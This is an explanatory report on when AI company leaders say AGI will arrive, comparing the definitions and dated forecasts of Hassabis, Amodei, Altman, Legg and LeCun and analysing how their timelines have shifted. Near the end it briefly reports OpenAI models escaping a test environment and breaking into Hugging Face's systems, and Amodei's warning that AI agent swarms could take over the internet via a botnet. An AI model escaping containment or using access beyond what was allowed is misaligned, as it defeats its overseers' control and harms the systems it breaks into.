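# What AI company leaders say about when AGI will arrive, and their case for preparing before it does

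## What do company leaders mean by AGI, and what counts as a timeline?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that, unlike a chess program, can do all or nearly all the cognitive work people can do, from writing software to designing an experiment or learning an unfamiliar job. Several frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, say they aim to build AGI, and their leaders regularly tell the public that it is near. Some leaders name a year, while others don't but argue that society should prepare anyway. The value of such a statement depends on what the speaker means by AGI and how firmly they commit to a date.

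The term AGI is older than the companies. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it from about 2002. It began as a fringe group's term. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that anyone who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase".

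### The speakers

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Greg Brockman left the payments firm Stripe in 2015 to co-found OpenAI and is now its president (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and ran it until August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while still leading the drug-discovery firm Isomorphic Labs. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations on 5 August without the title of chief executive. Hassabis therefore no longer manages the people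 who build the models, but he still advises on the models and on AGI strategy. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, is its chief AGI scientist.

Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, now heads Microsoft AI, and Satya Nadella is Microsoft's chief executive. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, controls its rival SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta to start his own company. He is the dissenter in this group, as he dislikes the term AGI and doubts that language models lead to human-level intelligence.

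### Definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is hard to measure because "most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations. The charter also leaves open whether physical work such as bricklaying counts, which matters for a system that runs on a computer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note the same vagueness in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked. OpenAI's newer statement of aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), uses both "AGI" and "superintelligence" without defining either. The term AGI once had legal force because it was a contractual trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that it no longer was one, in remarks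 reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

Hassabis defines AGI in cognitive rather than economic terms, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. Those capabilities include scientific invention, so his "Einstein test" is whether a system could discover general relativity from the physics that came before it. A system that excels at most abilities but lacks one does not qualify. Legg sets a lower bar for what he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can. Because their definitions differ, these two founders of the same laboratory can give different dates without disagreeing about the technology.

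Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to turn a definition of this kind into a score. They used a standard psychological theory of human cognition to split general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and compared models with a well-educated adult. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, with severe gaps in long-term memory. Those scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to the level of today's models. The unevenness across domains is a more useful finding than the overall scores, because an average can rise a long way while one ability stays near zero.

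Amodei (2026) gives the most detailed definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, though he prefers the term "powerful AI". He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It has every interface available to a person working remotely and uses them all with more skill than the most capable people. It completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when a good employee would. It has no body, but can control robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

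Powerful AI is therefore a much higher standard than the one in OpenAI's charter. It comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Musk's usual standard, AI smarter than the smartest human, is similarly high. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, and that this confuses how capable a system is with how general it is. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

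Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. It works directly inside ordinary software. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) lists OpenAI's examples, which are laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city scene, and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. The model also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

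Astra easily qualifies as AGI if generality is the only test. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived once people could ask language models for an open-ended range of things that nobody had trained them to do, and by that standard Astra's 2023 predecessors also qualify. Whether Astra meets the charter's definition is arguable. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI in that sense, and Brockman ended the launch briefing with the words in that headline. But a set of demonstrations, however good, does not establish that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

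Astra fails Hassabis's definition because it lacks the brain's ability to learn from little data. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would reason and learn better than people after reading far less than they do, whereas current models are trained on the whole internet. Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it only does what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. That is one user's impression two weeks after the release. If it is right, Astra is not powerful AI either, since powerful AI has to exceed the most capable people in most fields. Mathematics may be the exception. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an October interview published by Cheeky Pint (2026), Altman discussed OpenAI's internal experiments in proving problems like Navier–Stokes, a famous question about the flow of fluids.

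Some of the speakers judge AI by its economic effects. Suleyman has proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn the money into $1 million. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones and offered a different benchmark, a world economy growing at 10 per cent a year. An AI could meet every definition above years before the economy reached Nadella's benchmark. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people tend to merge when they talk about "AGI arriving": a system with the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; businesses use it widely; and the effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across manufacturing. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users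 within two months. Even so, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Wording alone can move an estimate by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### How to express a timeline

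A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. No one is sure of the date, so a timeline can be properly expressed only as a set of probabilities over years. The table shows the timelines of two invented forecasters who use the same definition of AGI.

| AGI arrives by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 2% |
| 2028 | 18% | 5% |
| 2030 | 38% | 12% |
| 2032 | 50% | 18% |
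| 2035 | 62% | 28% |
| 2040 | 75% | 42% |
| 2045 | 81% | 50% |
| 2060 | 88% | 65% |
| Later than 2060, or never | 12% | 35% |

A forecaster's median is the year by which they think there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI will have arrived. A's median is 2032 and B's is 2045. The median may not be the most likely single year. A gives 2028 a 12 per cent chance, more than any other year, so A can truthfully call 2028 the most likely date even though their median is 2032.

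"AGI could come as early as 2028" is a far weaker claim. A, who puts the probability at 18 per cent, and B, who puts it at 5 per cent, can both say it, even though their medians are 13 years apart. It commits them only to a probability above zero, so neither would be wrong if 2028 passed without AGI.

"AGI by 2030", with no percentage attached, is a stronger claim than either of these, because listeners will assume the speaker expects it to happen. Neither A nor B should say it, since both think it is probably false. It is also the only one of these claims that could be proven false if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, provided people agree on what AGI is.

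Timelines also move later as time passes without AGI. Suppose 2028 ends without AGI and A has learned nothing else. A then removes the 18 per cent assigned to 2027 and 2028 and rescales the rest. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 38 per cent to (38 − 18) / (100 − 18), or about 24 per cent, and the median moves from 2032 to 2035. A forecaster's date can therefore move three years later over two years without a change of mind or an error. A date that moves later year after year is suspicious if the forecaster had claimed to be nearly certain.

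Public statements about AGI seldom give both a probability and a period. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but might also be considerably further out, which is an as-early-as claim. He also wrote of "a strong chance it could be very soon", which describes the probability of a possibility and gives no number. OpenAI is more specific in its charter, where it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a statement about a median because it gives a probability and a period, although OpenAI calls its own timeline uncertain in the same document. A forecast is dated if it names a year, a range or a probability by a year. A statement such as "AGI is close" is undated, so it can't be judged wrong by any particular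 year.

### What the estimates rest on

Scaling laws are measured regularities by which models improve as computing power and data grow. Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues published the best-known ones in 2020. They found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls as a power of the computing power that goes into training, with an exponent of about 0.05:

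loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in computing power thus cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group that Sarma and colleagues cite, estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or roughly tenfold every year and a half. Forecasters can extrapolate that trend for as long as money, chips and electricity hold out. Predicting a date for AGI takes a further assumption, because the formula predicts loss and nobody knows what loss corresponds to doing a lawyer's job. In his 2026 essay, Amodei goes further than the 2020 result and says that with more computing power and more training tasks, AI systems get predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill that anyone can measure. That partly connects computing power to the ability to do a job, but it leaves out the skills that nobody has worked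 out how to measure.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building better AI. Better models speed up research, and faster research brings the next model sooner. This process has begun. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, as instrumental in creating itself. According to Fried, OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years.

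How much the loop speeds up research depends on the work that AI cannot yet take over. If AI does a share *p* of the research instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. That is twice as fast when AI does half, ten times at 90 per cent, and a hundred times at 99. The last few per cent therefore matter more than the first fifty, which is why Sarma and colleagues place the threshold of concern at automation of the whole research process. The work that AI does not speed up also includes waiting for scarce chips to finish an experiment, even if no human is involved. Someone who expects AI to take over nearly all of the work can therefore hold a much shorter timeline than the scaling trend alone would support, while someone who looks at the same models but expects chips and experiments to remain the bottleneck can hold a longer one.

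## Which dates and ranges have they given, and how have these moved?

Hassabis has forecast AGI more often than most of his peers, and his dates have moved the most. Amodei's have barely changed, and Legg's have not changed. The table lists the main dated forecasts by these three and Altman, and includes LeCun as the dissenter. For forecasts such as "three years away", the last column gives the year counted from the date of the remark.

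| Speaker | Date said | Claim | What would arrive | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | All human cognitive capabilities | 2028–2030 |
| Hassabis | Spring 2025 | Five to ten years | Same | 2030–2035 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | 50% by the end of the decade; also "five to 10 years away" | Same | Median 2030; 2031–2036 |
| Hassabis | April 2026 | A very good chance within five years | Same | By 2031 |
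| Hassabis | June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | Same | 2029–2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | Same | 2028–2029 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Two to three years | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | 2027–2028 |
| Amodei | 2025, in Paris | By 2026 or 2027 | Everything a person can do, at Nobel level in many fields | 2026–2027 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer" | AI better than people at everything | 2027–2028 |
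| Altman | September 2024 | "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence | About 2030–2035 |
| Altman | January 2025 | Possibly within the current US presidential term | AGI as in OpenAI's charter | By January 2029 |
| Altman | September 2025 | "very surprised" if not by 2030 | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 |
| Altman | February 2026 | Perhaps "only a couple of years away" | "early versions of true superintelligence" | About 2028 |
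| Altman | August 2026 | By the end of the year | An internal system that OpenAI could call AGI | 2026 |
| Legg | 2011, and since | 50% by 2028 | Human-level AI, now "minimal AGI" | Median 2028 |
| LeCun | January 2026 | Never, by training language models alone | Human-level intelligence | None given |

### Hassabis

In May 2023 Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal conference to expect "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", as Fortune (2023) reported. He gave a range in January 2025, telling Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was probably three to five years away. Models at that time still lacked reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), and were very strong at some tasks but surprisingly weak at others.

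Within months he was giving a longer range of five to ten years. He repeated it in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos where, according to the transcript, he also stood by an earlier estimate of a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade. These two answers are hard to reconcile, because an even chance of AGI by the end of 2030 puts half of the probability before the five-to-ten-year window opens. People round their numbers when they speak on stage, so small differences between interviews may mean nothing.

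His forecasts then became shorter. In April 2026 he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻. ChainCatcher reported that he explained why he believed AGI was achievable by 2030 at the AI Ascent 2026 summit, held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He gave the same year, plus or minus one, in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June. The automatic transcript prints the year as "20, 30", and the Shanghai article reported the remark as three to five years, plus or minus one, which is a much wider range. His reason was that AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, had become useful in people's work that year. Several developments he had expected later had also come together.

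In October he told Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal that AGI might be two to three years away. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) summarises the interview. The newspaper reported that earlier in 2026 he had forecast three to five years. But Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, points out that other outlets had reported longer timelines from Davos and from a summit in India in February, and says the exact trajectory is disputed.

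Hassabis kept essentially the same definition while his dates moved, and he considers invention the hardest of the capabilities it covers. He told Kantrowitz that a system could play Go at world-champion level, but asked whether one could have invented the game. His Einstein test applies the same standard to physics. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

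By 1911 most of the ideas behind general relativity had been published. Physicists had special relativity, and Einstein had already proposed the theory's starting point, that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's laws predict. Someone still had to see how these were connected and find the equations. A system that did so would have produced a new theory, whereas proving a famous conjecture only answers a question someone has already asked.

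The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might fail for lack of data even if it had the creativity. A single later physics text in the training data could also reveal the answer. Hardly any human physicist would pass, so a system could meet Legg's standard of doing what people typically can and still fail the Einstein test for years. Hassabis's October forecast is therefore bolder than it sounds, because he expects a machine with the creativity of the greatest scientists by about 2029.

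### Amodei

Amodei wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2025, according to Kanchwala, he predicted that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. In Paris the same year, he expected a model by 2026 or 2027 that could match a Nobel laureate in many fields.

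At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, who had chaired the Paris conversation, asked Amodei whether he stood by the date. He said he didn't think it would turn out to be far off. Later in the session he said AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. One to two years from then is 2027 to 2028 again, so his forecast had not moved in a year.

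Others tend to drop the hedges when they report Amodei's forecasts. In the Davos transcript, he says that models might be six to twelve months from doing most, maybe all, of a software engineer's work. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports this as a prediction that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Amodei also stood by his earlier forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years. Kahn's version omits "entry-level", so it covers far more jobs. Amodei may have spoken more strongly elsewhere in Davos that week, but the transcript is better evidence of what he is committed to.

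### Altman

Altman's forecasts are the hardest to compare because he seldom forecasts the same milestone twice. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means two to four thousand days, the period would end between early 2030 and late summer 2035. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He also suggested that AGI might arrive during the current presidential term, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki.

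In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030, as Fortune reported. This is one of his firmer statements about timing, because it in effect gives a date by which he expects such models to exist. His description of them is vague, however, since a chess program already does something that people cannot. He was more specific about scientific discoveries that people could not make unaided, which he thought would become very plausible in another couple of years and would start to feel like superintelligence.

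He next gave a forecast at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where he said he believed early versions of "true superintelligence" may be only a couple of years away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). This is at least two years earlier than a natural reading of "a few thousand days", although both statements are about what may happen. He added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration," he said, according to Sharma in *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*.

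The date in that second forecast is clear, but intellectual capacity has no unit. Enough copies of a fairly ordinary model would satisfy the forecast if the term means the amount of thinking that gets done, but even a very large number might never satisfy it if the term means the ability to solve the hardest problems. People could therefore agree on what data centres can do at the end of 2028 and still disagree about whether Altman was right.

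In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan with a milestone that is easier to check. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) reported that they believe AI systems may be doing a substantial part of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. OpenAI could measure this by counting the experiments its models design and run, though it would have to define "substantial".

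By the end of August, Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system it could call AGI before the year was out. The Japanese news site Ledge.ai reported this in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), along with the claim that Astra already worked at the level of an AI research intern. His date is the nearest in the table but also the hardest for outsiders to check, since OpenAI would be judging an unreleased system by its own standard. Days later, Brockman was already welcoming people to the AGI era. Altman's remarks about the singularity, the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding, are even less precise. ABC News published *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) in July, but on a podcast in December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

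### Legg and LeCun

Legg said in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he has kept to that estimate. Keeping it unchanged requires new evidence in its favour, because a forecaster who learns nothing new has to lower the probability as the deadline approaches and AGI has not arrived.

Suppose that in 2011 Legg had spread his 50 per cent evenly over the 17 years from 2012 to 2028, at just under 3 points a year. By the end of 2026, 15 of those years would have passed without AGI, removing about 44 points. That would leave only 6 points for 2027 and 2028, out of 56 for all the futures still possible, which gives a chance of roughly 11 per cent. To say 50 per cent now, Legg must think that progress since 2011 has been strong enough to raise the chance from about one in nine to one in two. A different spread would change these figures, but any forecaster who saw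 some chance of early success and still gives the same odds for the same date has raised their estimate for the remaining years, sometimes by a lot.

LeCun gives no year because he objects to the method of building on language models. At Davos in January 2026, he argued that these models succeed because language is easy, while the physical world is not. He said systems could pass the bar exam and write code, but there were no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves under all conditions. LeCun thinks these systems lack a world model, an internal picture of cause and effect that lets a system predict the results of its actions. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, hopes to train such models on video to predict events at an abstract level, rather than every pixel of the next frame.

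Robots are a weak objection to Amodei's forecast because powerful AI doesn't need a body. LeCun's point about planning applies more widely. He told the Davos audience he could not imagine building agents that cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Since then, agents built on language models have become useful at office work, as Hassabis said at Stanford. Either these agents predict consequences well enough, which means training on language does teach some cause and effect, or they can do the work without predicting consequences. Both possibilities weaken LeCun's argument, though neither proves that language models can reach human level.

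Hassabis shares some of LeCun's doubts. Kahn quotes him at Davos calling the systems of that time "nowhere near" AGI and suggesting that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. But he rejects the idea that language models are a dead end. In an interview published by CMSWire, he said the only open question is whether they are a key component of AGI or the only component. If they are one component among several, work on them is progress toward AGI and a date a few years away is reasonable. If LeCun is right, forecasters can learn almost nothing about when AGI will come from improvements in language models.

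### The Davos session of January 2026

Amodei and Hassabis debated timing in "The Day After AGI", a Davos session that Minton Beddoes chaired. Amodei based his forecast on recursive self-improvement, which both men described as a loop that AI might close. He said some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. He also named parts of the loop that AI cannot speed up, including chip manufacturing and model training time. He said he could easily see the process taking a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

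Hassabis agreed that AI was speeding up coding, but he thought coding and mathematics were special cases. A computer can check quickly whether a program runs or a proof holds, so a model can try many answers and learn from the ones that work. A chemist who wants to know whether a new compound behaves as predicted may have to make it and test it, which takes time however capable the model is.

He also thought that models could solve problems people set them but could not yet come up with the question or hypothesis themselves, which he called much harder. In a separate talk that week, Kahn reports, he listed other gaps: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He had also listed reasoning, planning and memory a year earlier. Amodei named no missing ability during the session, and the factors he said could slow progress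 all concerned hardware or time.

Hassabis was unsure whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human in it. He suggested that in some fields, closing the loop might require AGI. If so, the loop could not be what first produces AGI in those fields. He also counted working robots as part of AGI, which goes beyond his usual, purely cognitive definition. He expected physical hardware to limit how fast a system could improve itself.

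Amodei thought his difference with Hassabis over dates "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". The formula for research speed in the previous section shows how large a difference that alone could make. Suppose AGI were ten years of work away at the pace of human researchers. It would take one year if AI could do 90 per cent of that work instantly, and five years if AI could do half of it instantly. Two people who disagreed only about the share of the work AI can do could therefore be as far apart as Amodei and Hassabis were.

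Hassabis and Amodei also differed in how much their forecasts relied on a fast self-improvement loop. Amodei's short date depended on it, while Hassabis saw it as one of several routes to AGI. Hassabis said that if self-improvement was not enough on its own, other ideas would have to work, such as world models and continual learning. Evidence that the loop was slow would therefore push Amodei's forecast back much further than Hassabis's.

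Hassabis and Amodei were closer on what would follow, and neither expected AI to be an ordinary technology. Hassabis thought the next five years would bring the usual pattern of some jobs disappearing and new ones appearing, with entry-level work and internships affected first, and that AGI would then lead into "uncharted territory". Amodei expected labour markets to adapt at first, delaying job losses, until AI improved too quickly for them to keep up. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good for society. Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline to his own but saw no way to slow down while rivals in China were building the same technology.

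Minton Beddoes ended by asking what would have changed in a year. Amodei said to watch AI systems building AI systems, because that would determine whether AGI was imminent or a few more years away. Hassabis agreed and said to watch world models, continual learning and robotics too. By October Hassabis's forecast had moved much of the way towards Amodei's. His new range, late 2028 to late 2029, began less than a year after Amodei's ended.

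### How much of the change is a changed mind?

In spring 2025 Hassabis said five to ten years, and about 18 months later he said two to three. Part of that fall is only the calendar. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 will say "seven years" in 2025 and "six years" in 2026 without having learned anything. To separate the two effects, take the middle of each range and subtract the time that has passed:

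change of mind = (old midpoint − new midpoint) − time elapsed

The midpoint fell by 5 years, from 7.5 years away to 2.5. The passage of time accounts for 1.5 years of that drop, and the other 3.5 years, or 70 per cent, came from a revised forecast.

Hassabis's range moved from between spring 2030 and spring 2035 to between October 2028 and October 2029. The early end came forward by about a year and a half and the late end by about five and a half, so the range no longer includes any of the 2030s. By narrowing it from five years to one, Hassabis also expressed much more confidence, which needs its own evidence apart from the evidence for an earlier date.

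The result depends heavily on which earlier forecast one starts from.

| Earlier forecast | Midpoint then | Midpoint in October 2026 | Time elapsed | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: three to five years | 4 years | 2.5 years | 1.75 years | 0.25 years later |
| Spring 2025: five to ten years | 7.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.5 years earlier |
| January 2026: five to ten years | 7.5 years | 2.5 years | 0.75 years | 4.25 years earlier |

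Hassabis's estimate of the time left until AGI fell in the nine months after Davos, and 85 per cent of that fall reflects a change of mind rather than the passage of time. But his October 2026 estimate is no earlier than the one he gave Kantrowitz in January 2025. Three to five years from January 2025 centres on January 2029, and two to three years from October 2026 centres on April 2029. He moved his date several years later during 2025, then moved it earlier again in 2026.

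Midpoints are a crude measure because Hassabis never said how much probability his ranges contain. At Davos in January 2026, he also gave an even chance of AGI by the end of the decade. If the decade ends with 2030, his central date has since moved about 20 months earlier, compared with more than four years using midpoints. He says he is updating towards earlier dates, and all of these comparisons with January 2026 are consistent with that. But his October forecast is close to what he was already saying in January 2025, so headlines about a steadily shrinking timeline omit that his dates moved later before they moved earlier again.

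## What do they say when they give no date?

Hassabis named years in interviews in June and October 2026, but in his July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he named none and wrote that AGI "is probably only a few short years away". Leaders of frontier companies make many undated predictions like this. Some commit the speaker to almost nothing, while others are easier to test than they look.

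### "A few short years"

A reader could hold Hassabis to "probably", which means a chance above 50 per cent, and to "a few short years", which sets a limit, though the reader has to guess its length. His meaning of AGI is clear because he repeats his usual definition in the same sentence.

If "a few" means two to three years, AGI should arrive between July 2028 and July 2029, and the statement is wrong if it hasn't arrived by the end of July 2029. If "a few" means three to five years, AGI could arrive as late as the end of July 2031 without making the statement wrong. Both are ordinary uses of the phrase. Hassabis's June forecast of 2030, plus or minus a year, fits the longer reading, and his October forecast of two to three years fits the shorter one. The middle of his range moved about a year earlier between those months, yet he could have published the same sentence in either.

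Missing the deadline wouldn't quite prove him wrong either, because he said "probably". If a forecaster accurately gives events a 70 per cent chance, about three in ten still won't happen. One miss counts against a forecaster, but it takes several to show overconfidence.

A speaker who says every year that AGI is "a few years" away also pushes back the deadline each time, so the latest prediction can't yet be proved wrong. To test such a claim, a reader has to note when the speaker made it and decide in advance how many years "a few" means.

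The essay's other phrase about timing is even harder to test. Hassabis expects people to look back in decades to come and realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* traces the phrase to remarks he made in May. The metaphor suggests that he expects much larger changes, but it gives no timescale. He also leaves the verdict to people decades from now, who might still disagree about whether a singularity had happened.

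### "If these scaling laws continue"

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws had more than a decade of evidence behind them, and that if they "continue for only a year or two longer", powerful AI is likely. This amounts to a forecast for some time between June 2027 and June 2028 only if the scaling laws continue, and he gives no probability that they will.

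The overall chance has two parts:

P(powerful AI) = P(scaling continues) × P(powerful AI if it continues) + P(scaling stalls) × P(powerful AI if it stalls)

Amodei's "likely" describes only the second factor in the first part, so a reader who takes it as the overall chance overlooks the possibility that scaling stalls. If there is a 70 per cent chance that scaling continues, and a 70 per cent chance that it then suffices, the first part comes to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. The second part adds little. If new ideas had a 10 per cent chance of producing powerful AI in that time if scaling stalled, the total would rise by 3 points to 52 per cent.

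It also matters which trend has to continue. On a narrow reading, only the 2020 scaling law has to hold. Two more years of growth at the recent rate would multiply computing power by 16 to 25, which under that law would reduce prediction error by 13 to 15 per cent. That may or may not be enough for powerful AI. On Amodei's broader reading, general cognitive capabilities have to keep growing exponentially. If they do, powerful AI almost has to follow, but it is much less certain that they will.

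Someone might give the narrow version's condition a 95 per cent chance of being true, and its conclusion a 50 per cent chance if the condition is true, which makes the chance of both about 48 per cent. For the broad version they might say 55 and 90 per cent, which makes about 50. But if they used the narrow version to defend the condition and the broad one to defend the conclusion, they would multiply 95 by 90 per cent and wrongly get about 86.

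Amodei's claim would look wrong if the scaling laws held until June 2028 and powerful AI had not appeared. If scaling stalled in 2027, the claim would go untested. His Davos forecast in January had no such condition, so it could prove wrong even if scaling stalled.

### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

In his July essay, Hassabis wrote that the effect of AGI will be "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". He had made the same comparison in April, according to The Decoder. The comparison includes two numbers, so readers can work out what it would mean.

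Historians often date Britain's Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1840. A transformation ten times as fast would take eight years. If it were also ten times as big, it would bring a hundred times as much change per year. British income per person grew by perhaps half a per cent a year during the Industrial Revolution, and a hundred times that is 50 per cent a year. Nadella's benchmark for AGI is a world economy growing at 10 per cent a year, a fifth of that rate.

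Hassabis may have meant "impact" on something other than income, such as scientific discoveries, life expectancy or how many people change occupation, and each would give a different result. He doesn't say when the eight years begin, though AGI's arrival is the natural starting point. If they begin then, the comparison describes what happens after AGI, not when AGI will come. It would be wrong if, eight or so years after AGI, economies and daily life had changed only about as much as they did between 1760 and 1840.

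In the same essay, he compares AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire. The comparisons suggest how important AGI would be but not how quickly its effects would come, since factories took decades to gain much from electricity.

### Reports of acceleration from inside the companies

Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This was one of his two reasons for wanting companies to slow their gains in capability.

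This claim is about the present, so it should be easier to check than a claim about the future. It is wrong if models improved no faster after the middle of 2026 than before, or if they improved faster mainly for another reason, such as larger training runs.

The cause is hard to establish from outside, as GPT-6 Astra illustrates. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra was a bigger advance on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, than Sol had been on earlier models. Franzen reported that Clark based this on tests during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. That fits Amodei's account. But Astra was also OpenAI's largest training run, the first to use more than 100,000 specialised chips in pre-training and the first in which earlier models did much of the supervising. Outsiders can't tell from the size of the jump how much the added computing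 power and the AI supervision each contributed. OpenAI could find out by training similar models with and without AI help, but at that scale the experiment would be very expensive.

Brockman gave Thompson a more specific example from the design of Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip. With a month left before a deadline, the team had a model that kept finding ways to improve the design, and a way to check that the results were correct. They let it run and read its changes only later, when they recognised improvements from their own to-do list that they would never have had time to make. One story from a company's president doesn't show how much AI is speeding up research overall.

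Amodei doesn't put a number on "drastically" either. If AGI were four years away at the old pace, it would arrive in two years if the pace doubled, and in about three if the pace rose by 25 per cent. Readers need to know the size of the increase before they can turn a report of acceleration into a date.

The same essay does put a time limit on one claim. After OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Amodei worried that "in 6–12 months" a similar swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That means between March and September 2027. He was describing a capability, so he could still be right even if no such attack happens. Evaluators could test for that capability on a closed network.

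### Altman on the word AGI

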